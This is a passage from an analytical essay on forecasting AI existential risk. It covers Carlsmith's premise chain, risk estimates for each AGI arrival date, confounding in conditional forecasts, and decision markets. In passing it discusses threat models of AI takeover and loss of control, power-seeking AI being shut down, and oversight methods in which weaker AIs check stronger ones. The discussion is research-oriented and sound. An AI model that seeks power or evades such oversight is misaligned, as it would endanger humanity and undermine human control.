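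Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and offers a shorter chain of three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since Carlsmith already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many things to happen, and that estimating their probability in one go can hide this. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning should be tiny.

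Much of Carlsmith's chain passes that test. AI can't permanently disempower humanity without causing more than $1 trillion in damage, in any ordinary sense of damage, so the fourth premise excludes almost no route to the fifth. It can lower the overall estimate only if people misjudge the probabilities. The second and third premises pass less clearly, because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases and doubts that they make up most of the risk. Lifland's estimate rises from 30% to between 35% and 40% when it covers all existential catastrophes from AI.

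Soares also suggests writing a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these conditions had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5% and the risk 77.5%. Soares offers these numbers only as an illustration. Carlsmith answers that people might survive even if not all three conditions held, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem in 15 years. This is the same objection about omitted routes, applied to the pessimist's chain. Multiplying the probabilities gives a reliable total only when every step is necessary, whichever outcome the chain describes.

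The same method can be used on the date of AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry to the Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of the steps they consider necessary and get less than 1%. Good Judgment's superforecasters, who estimated the date directly, gave AGI by 2043 a 12% chance. The definitions differ, but a gap this large is what we would expect if Soares's objection is right. Anyone using the lower figure should first check how much Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised each step's probability after assuming the earlier steps.

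### What a single product hides

Small errors in the steps compound quickly. If the probabilities of Carlsmith's four middle premises were each 10 percentage points higher, the overall probability would be about 10%, and if each were 10 points lower, it would be about 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the premises give overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%.

Alex Bates's contest essay, which has a best estimate of about 1.6%, treats the steps as uncertain quantities instead of single numbers. Multiplying them gives a lopsided result. If three steps could each have a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, as before, but now vary independently, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Most of them give a small product, because one low step is enough to keep it small.

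| Product of the three steps | Combinations out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 7 |
| 2.5% to 8.1% | 12 |
| 12.5% | 1 |
| 22.5% to 73% | 7 |

The middle combination gives a risk of 4.5%, but the average is 12.5%, and the seven riskiest combinations account for more than three quarters of that average. Someone could truthfully say both that the risk is probably below 10% and that most of the danger comes from a minority of cases where the risk is far higher.

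The mean is the right figure for betting or for weighing costs against benefits, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe once uncertainty about the steps is included. A best estimate taken from the middle of a lopsided distribution will be lower. For example, the 12 overall estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's argument have a median of just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for about 12 percentage points of that mean.

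## Risk estimates for each possible arrival date of AGI

Carlsmith's 8% covers every date up to 2070 on which dangerous AI systems might become feasible, so it doesn't show how much riskier their arrival in 2030 would be than in 2060. In September 2022 Eli Lifland, one of the people who had assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, asked readers of two online forums how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods (Lifland 2022, *Forecasting thread*). Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked this.

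Lifland also posted the thread's only fully worked answer, which gives the probability that AGI arrives in each period and the risk if it does.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Chance of arrival in this period | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 38% | 17.10% |
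| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the sum of the products, 50.45%. Lifland started from a guess of about 50% and then worked out figures for the periods, so the match shows only that the answers are consistent. The chances of arrival add up to 100%, so the last row must also cover the possibility that AGI never arrives, unless Lifland had ruled that out.

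The risk falls by only five percentage points from one period to the next. Lifland explains this by dividing up the 50% of futures that go well. In 10% of all futures, alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) turns out to be fairly easy, so the arrival date hardly matters. In another 20%, success depends mostly on hard technical work, which extra years would probably help. In the last 20%, developers or governments must also slow down and coordinate, and Lifland wasn't sure that later arrival makes this more likely.

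### The same risks with newer dates

Between July 2022 and January 2026, Lifland's median date for AGI moved from about 2050 to January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland now works. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to about mid-2033.

If the 2022 risk figures still held, a median of mid-2033 would put Lifland's overall risk between 50% and 58%. Half of the probability would fall in periods with a risk of 55% or 60%, and the other half in periods with a risk of 45% to 55%.

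Two other forecasts give enough detail to fill in the whole table. In mid-2026, the median date for the first general AI on Metaculus was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects it much later, with an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050. The next table converts both forecasts into weights by interpolating linearly between the known dates. It then applies the weights to Lifland's risks and to the 2022 estimates from Metaculus users, which fall more steeply with later arrival, from 50% for the late 2020s to 15% for 2060 to 2099.

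| AGI arrives | Lifland's weights, 2022 | Metaculus weights, 2026 | Expert panel's weights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 9% | 42% | 4% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 38% | 18% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 10% | 31% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| **Overall risk, using Lifland's risks** | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| **Overall risk, using Metaculus risks** | 22% | 35% | 19% |

Some of these weights are guesses, namely the division of the last quarter of the Metaculus forecast and the panel's figure for the 2020s. Other reasonable guesses would change the totals by two or three points at most.

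Switching to Metaculus's much earlier dates adds only about six percentage points to the total under Lifland's nearly flat risks, but raises it by more than half under the Metaculus risks. How much a change in timelines should affect someone's estimate of total risk therefore depends on how steeply they think risk falls with time. The expert panel's dates are later than Lifland's 2022 dates, so they lower the total slightly.

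Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and clarified that these are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before August 2026, Lifland's group hadn't settled whether to assume this, though some of its forecasters already did. Using these dates as weights in the table leaves out the futures in which governments deliberately slow AI down, and so gives the early rows too much weight.

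### What the other respondents answered

About 40 people gave a figure for each period. The same poll ran on both forums and a few people voted twice, so the medians below exclude the duplicate votes that could be identified by name.

| AGI arrives | Median risk | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 86% | 3% and 99% |
| 2025–2029 | 72% | 3% and 99% |
| 2030–2039 | 65% | 3% and 96% |
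| 2040–2059 | 45% | 2% and 87% |
| 2060 or later | About 33% | 2% and 63% |

Of the 37 respondents who estimated the risk for AGI arriving in the late 2020s and for AGI arriving after 2060, 35 gave a lower risk for the later arrival. Katja Grace of AI Impacts lowered her estimate from 12% to 4%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, lowered his from 90% to 50%. The other two respondents raised theirs, one from 18% to 45% and the other from 36% to 63%.

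Two respondents who assumed the same arrival date could give risk estimates more than 90 percentage points apart, while changing the date from the late 2020s to after 2060 moved the median estimate by about 40 points. The respondents were forum readers who chose to take part, and many worked on AI safety, which probably explains why the medians are so high.

The thread didn't define AGI, as one reader pointed out. Lifland told another reader that the first misaligned AGI might not be capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if "AGI" means something relatively weak. A respondent who took AGI to mean software that can do the work of a competent office worker could expect several years to pass before any AI could overpower humanity. If the respondent instead pictured a system better than every human expert, they would expect much less time and see more risk in the same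 arrival date.

### Why later arrival might be safer

Most arguments that early AGI is riskier are based on having less time to prepare. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thought loss of control was more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to follow.

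A more detailed version appears in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from January 2026. It compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The two later dates allow eight or 18 more years for relevant fields such as cybersecurity to progress and for the people and money devoted to safety to accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supports some of this safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the movement would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

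The risk also depends on how fast AI improves after AGI arrives. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The software feedback loop is the fastest and will probably be the first that AI can run without human help, so an early surge would probably be fast. If each improvement is hard to make, AGI will arrive late and progress after it will be slow. Slow progress gives governments more warning. It also suits the most practical safety methods, which use trusted weaker AIs to check stronger ones and work badly when each new system is far more capable than the last.

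Lifland adds that later arrival probably comes with more warning events, meaning accidents bad enough to frighten governments into acting but not catastrophic.

### Why it might not be

Later AGI doesn't always give researchers more useful time for safety work. Much of that work needs powerful systems to study, and Lifland notes that longer timelines could even mean less time with them. Suppose that in one future capable models appear in 2025 and AGI arrives in 2032, while in another progress stalls, capable models don't appear until 2045, and AGI arrives in 2048. AGI comes 16 years later in the second future, but researchers have three years with capable models instead of seven.

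Later AGI might also be trained differently. Today's models learn first from human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to behave well. Forethought thinks this may make them unusually safe. An AI that learned from scratch by winning strategy games, for example, would probably be much harder to teach to behave well. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from the current method, and Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think early arrival less risky.

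Rivalry could also get worse. Lifland worried that a later race might have leaders with no concern for alignment, which would make an agreement harder. Forethought expects Chinese developers to have a better chance of leading by 2035, and an even chance by 2045. It also points out that every year before superintelligence carries some risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers.

Commenters on *AI 2040* raised a related problem with delay. One argued that if governments restrict large data centers but researchers keep publishing, someone may find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would be far harder to police. That commenter wanted a stricter slowdown, not faster development, and so was objecting only to certain ways of gaining time.

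In a Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill conclude that the risk of AI taking over is probably lower if AGI arrives later. They reach a different conclusion about other routes to existential catastrophe. Each roughly estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Taylor's scores were 0.21 for arrival in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both rated 2035 best, because early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power and late arrival gives authoritarian states more influence. They warn that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

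Some recent estimates vary far more with the response to AI than Lifland's did with the date. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a risk of AI takeover from 7% to 75%, depending on how much effort and political will go into preventing it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports similar estimates by Lifland for policies that begin in early 2029. With a verified international slowdown, Lifland gives a 28% chance of takeover, and with a race at nearly full speed, 75%. That is a gap of 47 points, compared with 15 points between the late 2020s and the period after 2060 in the 2022 thread. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers. The slowdown would also stretch the path from automated coding to AI capable of taking over from about one year to six, so the estimates don't separate extra time from extra effort. (Whether an early date itself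 *causes* higher risk is a further question.)

### Comparing people instead of dates

A newer survey asked about dates and risk separately. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the event. The published results cover 59 people. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

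Respondents who expected AGI sooner had a weak tendency to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, which means differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the data are also consistent with no correlation.

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show how any of these people think risk depends on when AGI arrives. Each gave one overall risk, averaged over all the dates they consider possible, and people differ in many ways besides their timelines. An example with four invented forecasters shows how misleading it can be to compare across people.

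| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Risk if by 2035 | Risk if later | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Cara | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dev | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ana and Ben both think AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early, yet Ben, who expects it sooner, reports far less risk. In a survey of these two, shorter timelines would be associated with lower risk estimates. Cara and Dev both think the arrival date doesn't affect the risk, but the one who expects AGI sooner reports more risk, so a survey of them would show the opposite association.

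Lifland avoided this problem by asking each person in the thread about several dates. The result of 35 out of 37 is much better evidence than the leaders' correlation that people think later arrival is safer, although the sample was no more representative.

Assuming that AGI arrives late is also different from adopting the views of someone who expects it to. One respondent to the thread, who had short timelines, had often said that humanity would probably be fine if people with longer timelines were right, and so was surprised to have given such high risks for the later periods. But to assume AGI in 2042, the respondent also had to imagine what had delayed it, such as a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. By then computing would be cheaper and progress after AGI would be faster. This future seemed more dangerous to the respondent than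 one in which AGI had simply been hard to build.

### What selection does to the correlation

People who think AGI is both distant and harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. Leaving them out can change the correlation between arrival date and risk, or create one where none exists. Suppose a population is split evenly into four groups: early date and high risk, early date and low risk, late date and high risk, and late date and low risk. Date and risk are uncorrelated in this population. If everyone except the last group attends the summit, half of the attendees with early dates give a high risk, but all of those with late dates do. Among attendees, the correlation between later dates and higher risk is +0.5.

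This kind of selection would partly hide the tendency for people with short timelines to see more risk, so the correlation among AI researchers in general could be stronger than −0.25. The narrow spread of the leaders' dates probably also weakens the measured correlation.

Social influence could have the opposite effect. If attendees pick up short timelines and high risk estimates from the same colleagues, the two will be correlated even if no one inferred one from the other. One critic of the survey objected that the organizers had invited people who mostly share a set of views and given them memos promoting some of those views. An organizer accepted that the group was selective but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The published answers don't show which effect is larger.

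### Whether people with short timelines forecast better

A reader might give more weight to the leaders with early dates if such people had a better record. Lifland used to give them less weight. In 2021, with a median forecast of 2060, Lifland generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased or selected toward short timelines.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI, strictly defined to cover every task, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

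Their median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were fairly accurate. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they forecast a top score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on a software test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the five tests averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

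The result is weak evidence for treating the two groups alike. All 421 people were forecasting the same five tests in the same year, and one new model can raise several of those scores at once. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might just have been lucky that year. The "later" group also included many people who expected HLMI in the early 2030s, so we can learn little from the comparison about those who expect it in 2060.

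Forecasters may disagree about what test scores imply rather than about the scores themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely on how much progress on tests reveals about progress toward HLMI, so both could forecast next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

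The survey's questions about AI's wider effects are more closely related to that disagreement, and the forecasters did worse on them. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI's comparison of the two groups covers only the five tests, so it doesn't show whether people with short timelines were better or worse at forecasting these effects.

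## Why risk given early AGI is not the same as the effect of early AGI

Nearly everyone who answered Lifland's thread gave a higher risk for early AGI than for late AGI. Their answers describe the risk they would expect if they *learned* that AGI had come early. The risk they would expect if someone *made* it come early, for instance by doubling spending on AI research, could differ.

An early arrival of AGI is also evidence about the conditions that led to it. If AGI appears in 2029, it was probably easier to build than many people thought, today's methods probably worked, and companies or countries were probably racing each other. These conditions all affect how dangerous AGI is, and they existed before it arrived.

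### An example in which the date does nothing

Suppose competition between AI developers is equally likely to be intense or calm. The chance of early AGI is 60% if competition is intense and 20% if it is calm. Intense competition also makes developers careless, so the risk of catastrophe is 20% if competition is intense and 5% if it is calm. At either level of competition, the risk is the same whether AGI comes early or late.

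Here is how 1,000 such futures divide up.

| | Early AGI | Catastrophes | Late AGI | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 300 | 60 | 200 | 40 |
| Calm competition | 100 | 5 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 65 | 600 | 60 |

The risk is 65/400, or about 16%, given early AGI and 60/600, or 10%, given late AGI. The early figure is higher only because 75% of the futures with early AGI have intense competition, compared with a third of those with late AGI.

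Suppose a government could delay AGI in all 400 early futures without changing anything else. The delay would prevent none of the 65 catastrophes, because the 300 futures with intense competition would still have a 20% risk and the other 100 would still have a 5% risk. Someone who read the gap between 16% and 10% as the effect of the date would wrongly expect the delay to prevent 25 of them.

Statisticians write do(E) for making E happen, as opposed to finding out that it has. With C for catastrophe, E for early AGI and z for the level of competition, the two quantities are:

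P(C | E) = Σ P(C | E, z) × P(z | E)

P(C | do(E)) = Σ P(C | E, z) × P(z)

Only the weights differ. The conditional probability weights each level of competition by how common it is among early futures, which gives 16%. The causal one uses how common it is overall, which gives (50% × 20%) + (50% × 5%) = 12.5%. For late AGI the causal figure is also 12.5%, so the effect of the date is zero. (The second formula assumes that competition is the only thing that influences both the date and the risk.)

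The distortion can also hide a real effect. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come from today's training methods or from some other method, and that today's methods are both faster and safer. Today's methods have a 60% chance of producing AGI early, and the risk is 10% if it is early and 5% if it is late. The other method has a 20% chance of producing it early, and the risk is 20% if it is early and 15% if it is late. Early arrival adds five percentage points to the risk with either method. Yet the overall conditional risks are almost the same, at 12.5% for early AGI and 11.7% for late AGI.

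### What a question has to hold fixed

To measure the effect of an early date, a question must hold fixed whatever influences both the date and the danger, such as the intensity of competition, the difficulty of the problem and the training method. It should not hold fixed anything the date itself changes. If early AGI is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety work, forecasters who are told to assume equal time will leave that effect out of their estimates.

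One approach is to ask for the risk of early and late AGI under intense competition, then under mild competition. This soon becomes unwieldy as more background factors are added. Three factors with two possible values each make eight combinations, and respondents would have to estimate the risk of both early and late AGI for each one, giving 16 estimates in total.

The alternative is to ask about a specific action. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows why the wording matters. FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage would be with and without a US law, passed before the end of 2026, that paused the training of the most advanced models. Claude answered 62% with the law and 8% without it, and gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. It put the risk higher with the law because it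 expected Congress to act that quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably do a lot of damage too, and not because it thought a pause would cause disasters.

FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the person making the decision, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It thinks this works only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is coming soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant to a charity usually meets all four requirements. The company's evidence is that the forecaster's reasoning looks right, which is weaker evidence than a record of correct answers.

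The arrival of AGI does not meet these requirements, because nobody decides the date. People make decisions that influence the date, but each decision also has other effects. An extra $100 billion of investment might bring AGI forward and intensify competition, while a lucky discovery in a university might bring it forward just as much without intensifying competition. "The effect of early AGI" therefore has no single value unless we specify what made AGI early.

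### Whether scenario forecasts "partially identify" the added risk

The Forecasting Research Institute writes that its slow and rapid scenarios allow it "to partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". In statistics, partially identifying an effect means narrowing its possible values to a range. The survey's fivefold gap, from 2% to 10% by 2100, narrows that range very little by itself.

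Suppose someone could bring about rapid progress in every future. The median expert on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and we have a risk estimate of 10% for those futures. We would also need to know how dangerous rapid progress would be in the other 80%, where progress would otherwise have been slower, but the survey didn't cover this. If that risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall risk under imposed rapid progress could range from 2% to 82%.

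Further assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose that futures headed for rapid progress are at least as dangerous as the others at any given pace, perhaps because competition is fiercer. Then 10% is, if anything, too high for the risk a typical future would face under rapid progress, and 2% is too low for its risk under slow progress, so imposing rapid instead of slow progress adds at most eight percentage points. If we also assume that faster progress never makes people safer on average, the effect is between zero and eight points. This would be partial identification in the proper sense. But if futures headed for rapid progress are the safer ones, say because today's methods turn out to produce well-behaved AI, eight points is the minimum. Neither assumption appears in the institute's summary.

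The survey contains some evidence about which reading is better. The panelists' main explanation for the gap is the shorter time to adapt, so they evidently think early AGI causes at least part of the gap. Their other forecasts offer a rough check. If the gap arose mainly because rapid progress tends to accompany a more turbulent world, the risk of wars and pandemics should also be higher under rapid progress, but the risk left over for catastrophes without AI was about five percentage points in both scenarios. This makes general turbulence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that something specific to AI, such as a race between developers, causes both the rapid progress and the higher risk.

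The cybercrime forecasts are evidence of the opposite. Even the forecasts for 2026 differ between the scenarios, which must be partly because rapid progress by 2030 implies that AI is more capable today.

Karger and colleagues are more explicit about the problem in their study of the US economy. The economists they surveyed expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 under rapid AI progress and 59.2% under slow progress. They multiply the difference by the current adult population to get about 11 million people, and in the abstract they attribute "around 10 million lost jobs" to AI. In a footnote, they caution that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways, so the gap isn't "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone". They also asked respondents directly how much each of six policies would change growth and employment, which is a causal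 question. Answers to a similar question about an outside push to AI progress would better support a claim about added risk.

The same caution applies to forecasts of benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria under rapid AI progress, but a world with rapid progress may also be richer and more peaceful, with more to spend on medicine.

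### The dispute over markets that choose policies

Public forecasting sites run some conditional questions about AI that nobody should read causally. One is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a very thinly traded market on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The probability was 45% if people shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if they don't. A shutdown would show that AI systems do seek power, which is a reason to expect more risk, but shutting down a dangerous AI presumably doesn't itself triple the risk.

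The same market gave 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. These are the same kind of probabilities as the ones about shutdowns, although a causal reading is more tempting here because fast growth could plausibly do harm.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use conditional markets to make decisions. A company considering replacing its chief executive would open two markets in its future share price and compare the prices. One market would refund all bets if the chief executive stayed, and the other would do so if the chief executive left. Hanson calls the version for governments "futarchy".

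*From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses an election in Maine to defend conditional markets as a guide to decisions. In one day, the market probability that a Democratic candidate would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability of a Democratic victory rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in the probability of victory by 0.87, the rise in the probability of dropping out, suggests that the candidate was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. According to the post, this estimate works only if the news affected the party's chances mainly by changing whether the candidate would drop out. The post argues that conditional markets would directly give the probability of victory with and without the candidate, and that a decision maker needs exactly these two probabilities.

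In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight denies that last step. Suppose a new chief executive would slightly raise the share price, but traders have heard that the chair of the board may want to ruin the current chief executive. A firing would suggest that the rumor is true and that the chair might damage the company in other ways. The price conditional on a firing could then be lower, even though the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made the general argument earlier. Hanson, who invented the proposal, had already listed the problem as "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002.

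Hanson's main reply is that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that prices don't reflect. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests letting the market make the decision, or letting insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made.

Dynomight answers that letting the market decide isn't enough, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice. But a buyer of coin B's contract wins if other traders discover that the coin always lands heads, and probably gets a refund if they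 discover that it always lands tails, so the contract is worth far more than 59 cents.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, in which traders learned the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that they had priced coin B well above coin A until then, although everyone knew A was more likely to land heads. The closing prices were right. Hanson accepts that the earlier prices were badly biased and blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information comes out, then someone decides. His remedy is to hold the market just before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible moment and include "wait" as an option.

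Forecasters also need incentives to report honestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organizer always picks the option with the best forecast, reporting what they believe is not always traders' best strategy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen.

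The standard solution is to choose partly at random. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 5% chance of selection, the market multiplies the payoffs on it by 20 when it is selected, so traders have as much reason to forecast it carefully as they do for any other study. The drawback, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), is that the organizer must sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. Hanson's version limits this drawback by randomly rejecting only about 5% of the proposals that the market has approved. Traders would probably then have to bet specifically on the random rejections, because otherwise the price for "rejected" would also cover proposals that failed on their merits.

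Both sides accept that conditional prices can mislead, and they disagree mostly about how easily an organizer can prevent this. Nobody can prevent it for the arrival date of AGI, because no market or official sets the date, nobody can choose it at random, and years of news will come between the forecast and the event. So even someone who fully accepts Hanson's defense has no reason to read Metaculus's risk estimates for each arrival period, such as 28% for the 2030s and 15% for 2060 to 2099, as measuring the effect of the date on risk.

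(The 50% for the late 2020s has an additional problem. Metaculus shows exactly the same figure for 2022 to 2024, so it may be a default setting and not a forecast. If so, the 35% total calculated earlier from Metaculus's risks and its 2026 dates is unreliable, because 21 of those points come from the 50%.)

### Conditions that the forecaster thinks nearly impossible

A conditional forecast is also difficult when the condition seems nearly impossible, like the pause law that Claude Opus 5 thought 1.5% likely, because the forecaster has to imagine having been wrong about much else. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. To estimate the risk given AGI by 2030, they would have had to set aside most of what they believed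 about AI.

A hypothetical forecaster is 95% sure of a cautious view of AI and gives a rival view a 5% chance of being right.

| | Cautious view | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the view is right | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe, whatever the date | 1% | 20% |

For this forecaster, the overall risk is about 2% and the chance of AGI by 2030 is about 1.1%. Almost all of that 1.1% comes from the rival view, so if AGI arrives by 2030, the rival view is 91% likely to be right. The risk given AGI by 2030 is therefore about 18%, nine times the overall figure, even though the risk doesn't depend on the date under either view. The 18% comes almost entirely from the rival view's estimate of the risk, which the forecaster may understand poorly.

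*Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives an example in which one event is evidence for another without affecting it. You know that either Jim or Kim has the right probabilities for rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and Jim thinks both are likelier than Kim does. If it rains in New Orleans, you have more reason to trust Jim, and so to expect bad air in Shanghai, even though the rain has no effect on the air there. Similarly, the early arrival of AGI would be a reason to trust the people who predicted it, many of whom also predict that it will be dangerous.

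Small errors can also greatly change a conditional estimate when the condition is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to AGI by 2030, and a 0.1% chance to both AGI by 2030 and a catastrophe. Those estimates imply a 10% risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2030. Changing the 0.1% to 0.2% would double that risk to 20%, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Conditional prediction markets don't help much, because traders have little reason to study a contract that will almost certainly end in a refund.

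### Only one branch can be scored

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) sets out how the site handles questions that come in two halves, one assuming that an event happens and the other that it doesn't. When the outcome is known, Metaculus scores only the half whose condition came true. (Metaculus presents the pairs as a step toward measuring the impact of events and policy decisions, but it also tells users that a good pair may link two events that share a cause. In such a pair, the difference between the halves needn't be an effect.)

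The effect of early AGI is the difference between the risk if AGI comes early and the risk if it comes late, and only one of these conditions will occur. Suppose Eva puts the risk at 20% if AGI comes early and 2% if it comes late, while Finn answers 20% to both. If AGI comes early, they get identical scores, even though only Eva thinks the date matters. In the Metaculus question on arrival periods, which is due to close in 2125, AGI can first arrive in only one of the five periods, so the answers for the other four can never be tested.

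Even the condition that comes true gives only one outcome to score. If AGI arrives without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 2% scores slightly better than one who said 10%, but both thought that outcome likely, so it is only weak evidence of who was right. If humanity dies out, no one is scored. In the Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 142 forecasters arrived at 2%, though any who cared only about points should have answered as close to zero as the site allows.

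Reciprocal scoring, the tournament's method of rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, is a partial solution to this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that its inventors meant it for conditional and counterfactual questions as well as questions about the distant future. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people rewarded this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But the experimenters could measure accuracy only on questions whose answers eventually became known. If everyone on a panel mistook the conditional risk for the causal one when forecasting the effect of early AGI, they would agree with one another and score well.

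## How conditional estimates are used in planning

Planners can use some conditional risks without knowing whether early AGI causes the danger or merely tends to accompany it. They can keep an overall risk estimate up to date by changing only the probabilities of the conditions, not the conditional risks. To choose between plans, they must also estimate how much each plan would help if AGI came early and if it came late.

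### Updating the overall risk when expected dates change

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress, so the table below uses an assumed 5%. The first row weights these risks by the panel's probabilities for the scenarios, scaled to add up to 100%. The second row is for someone who now expects faster progress.

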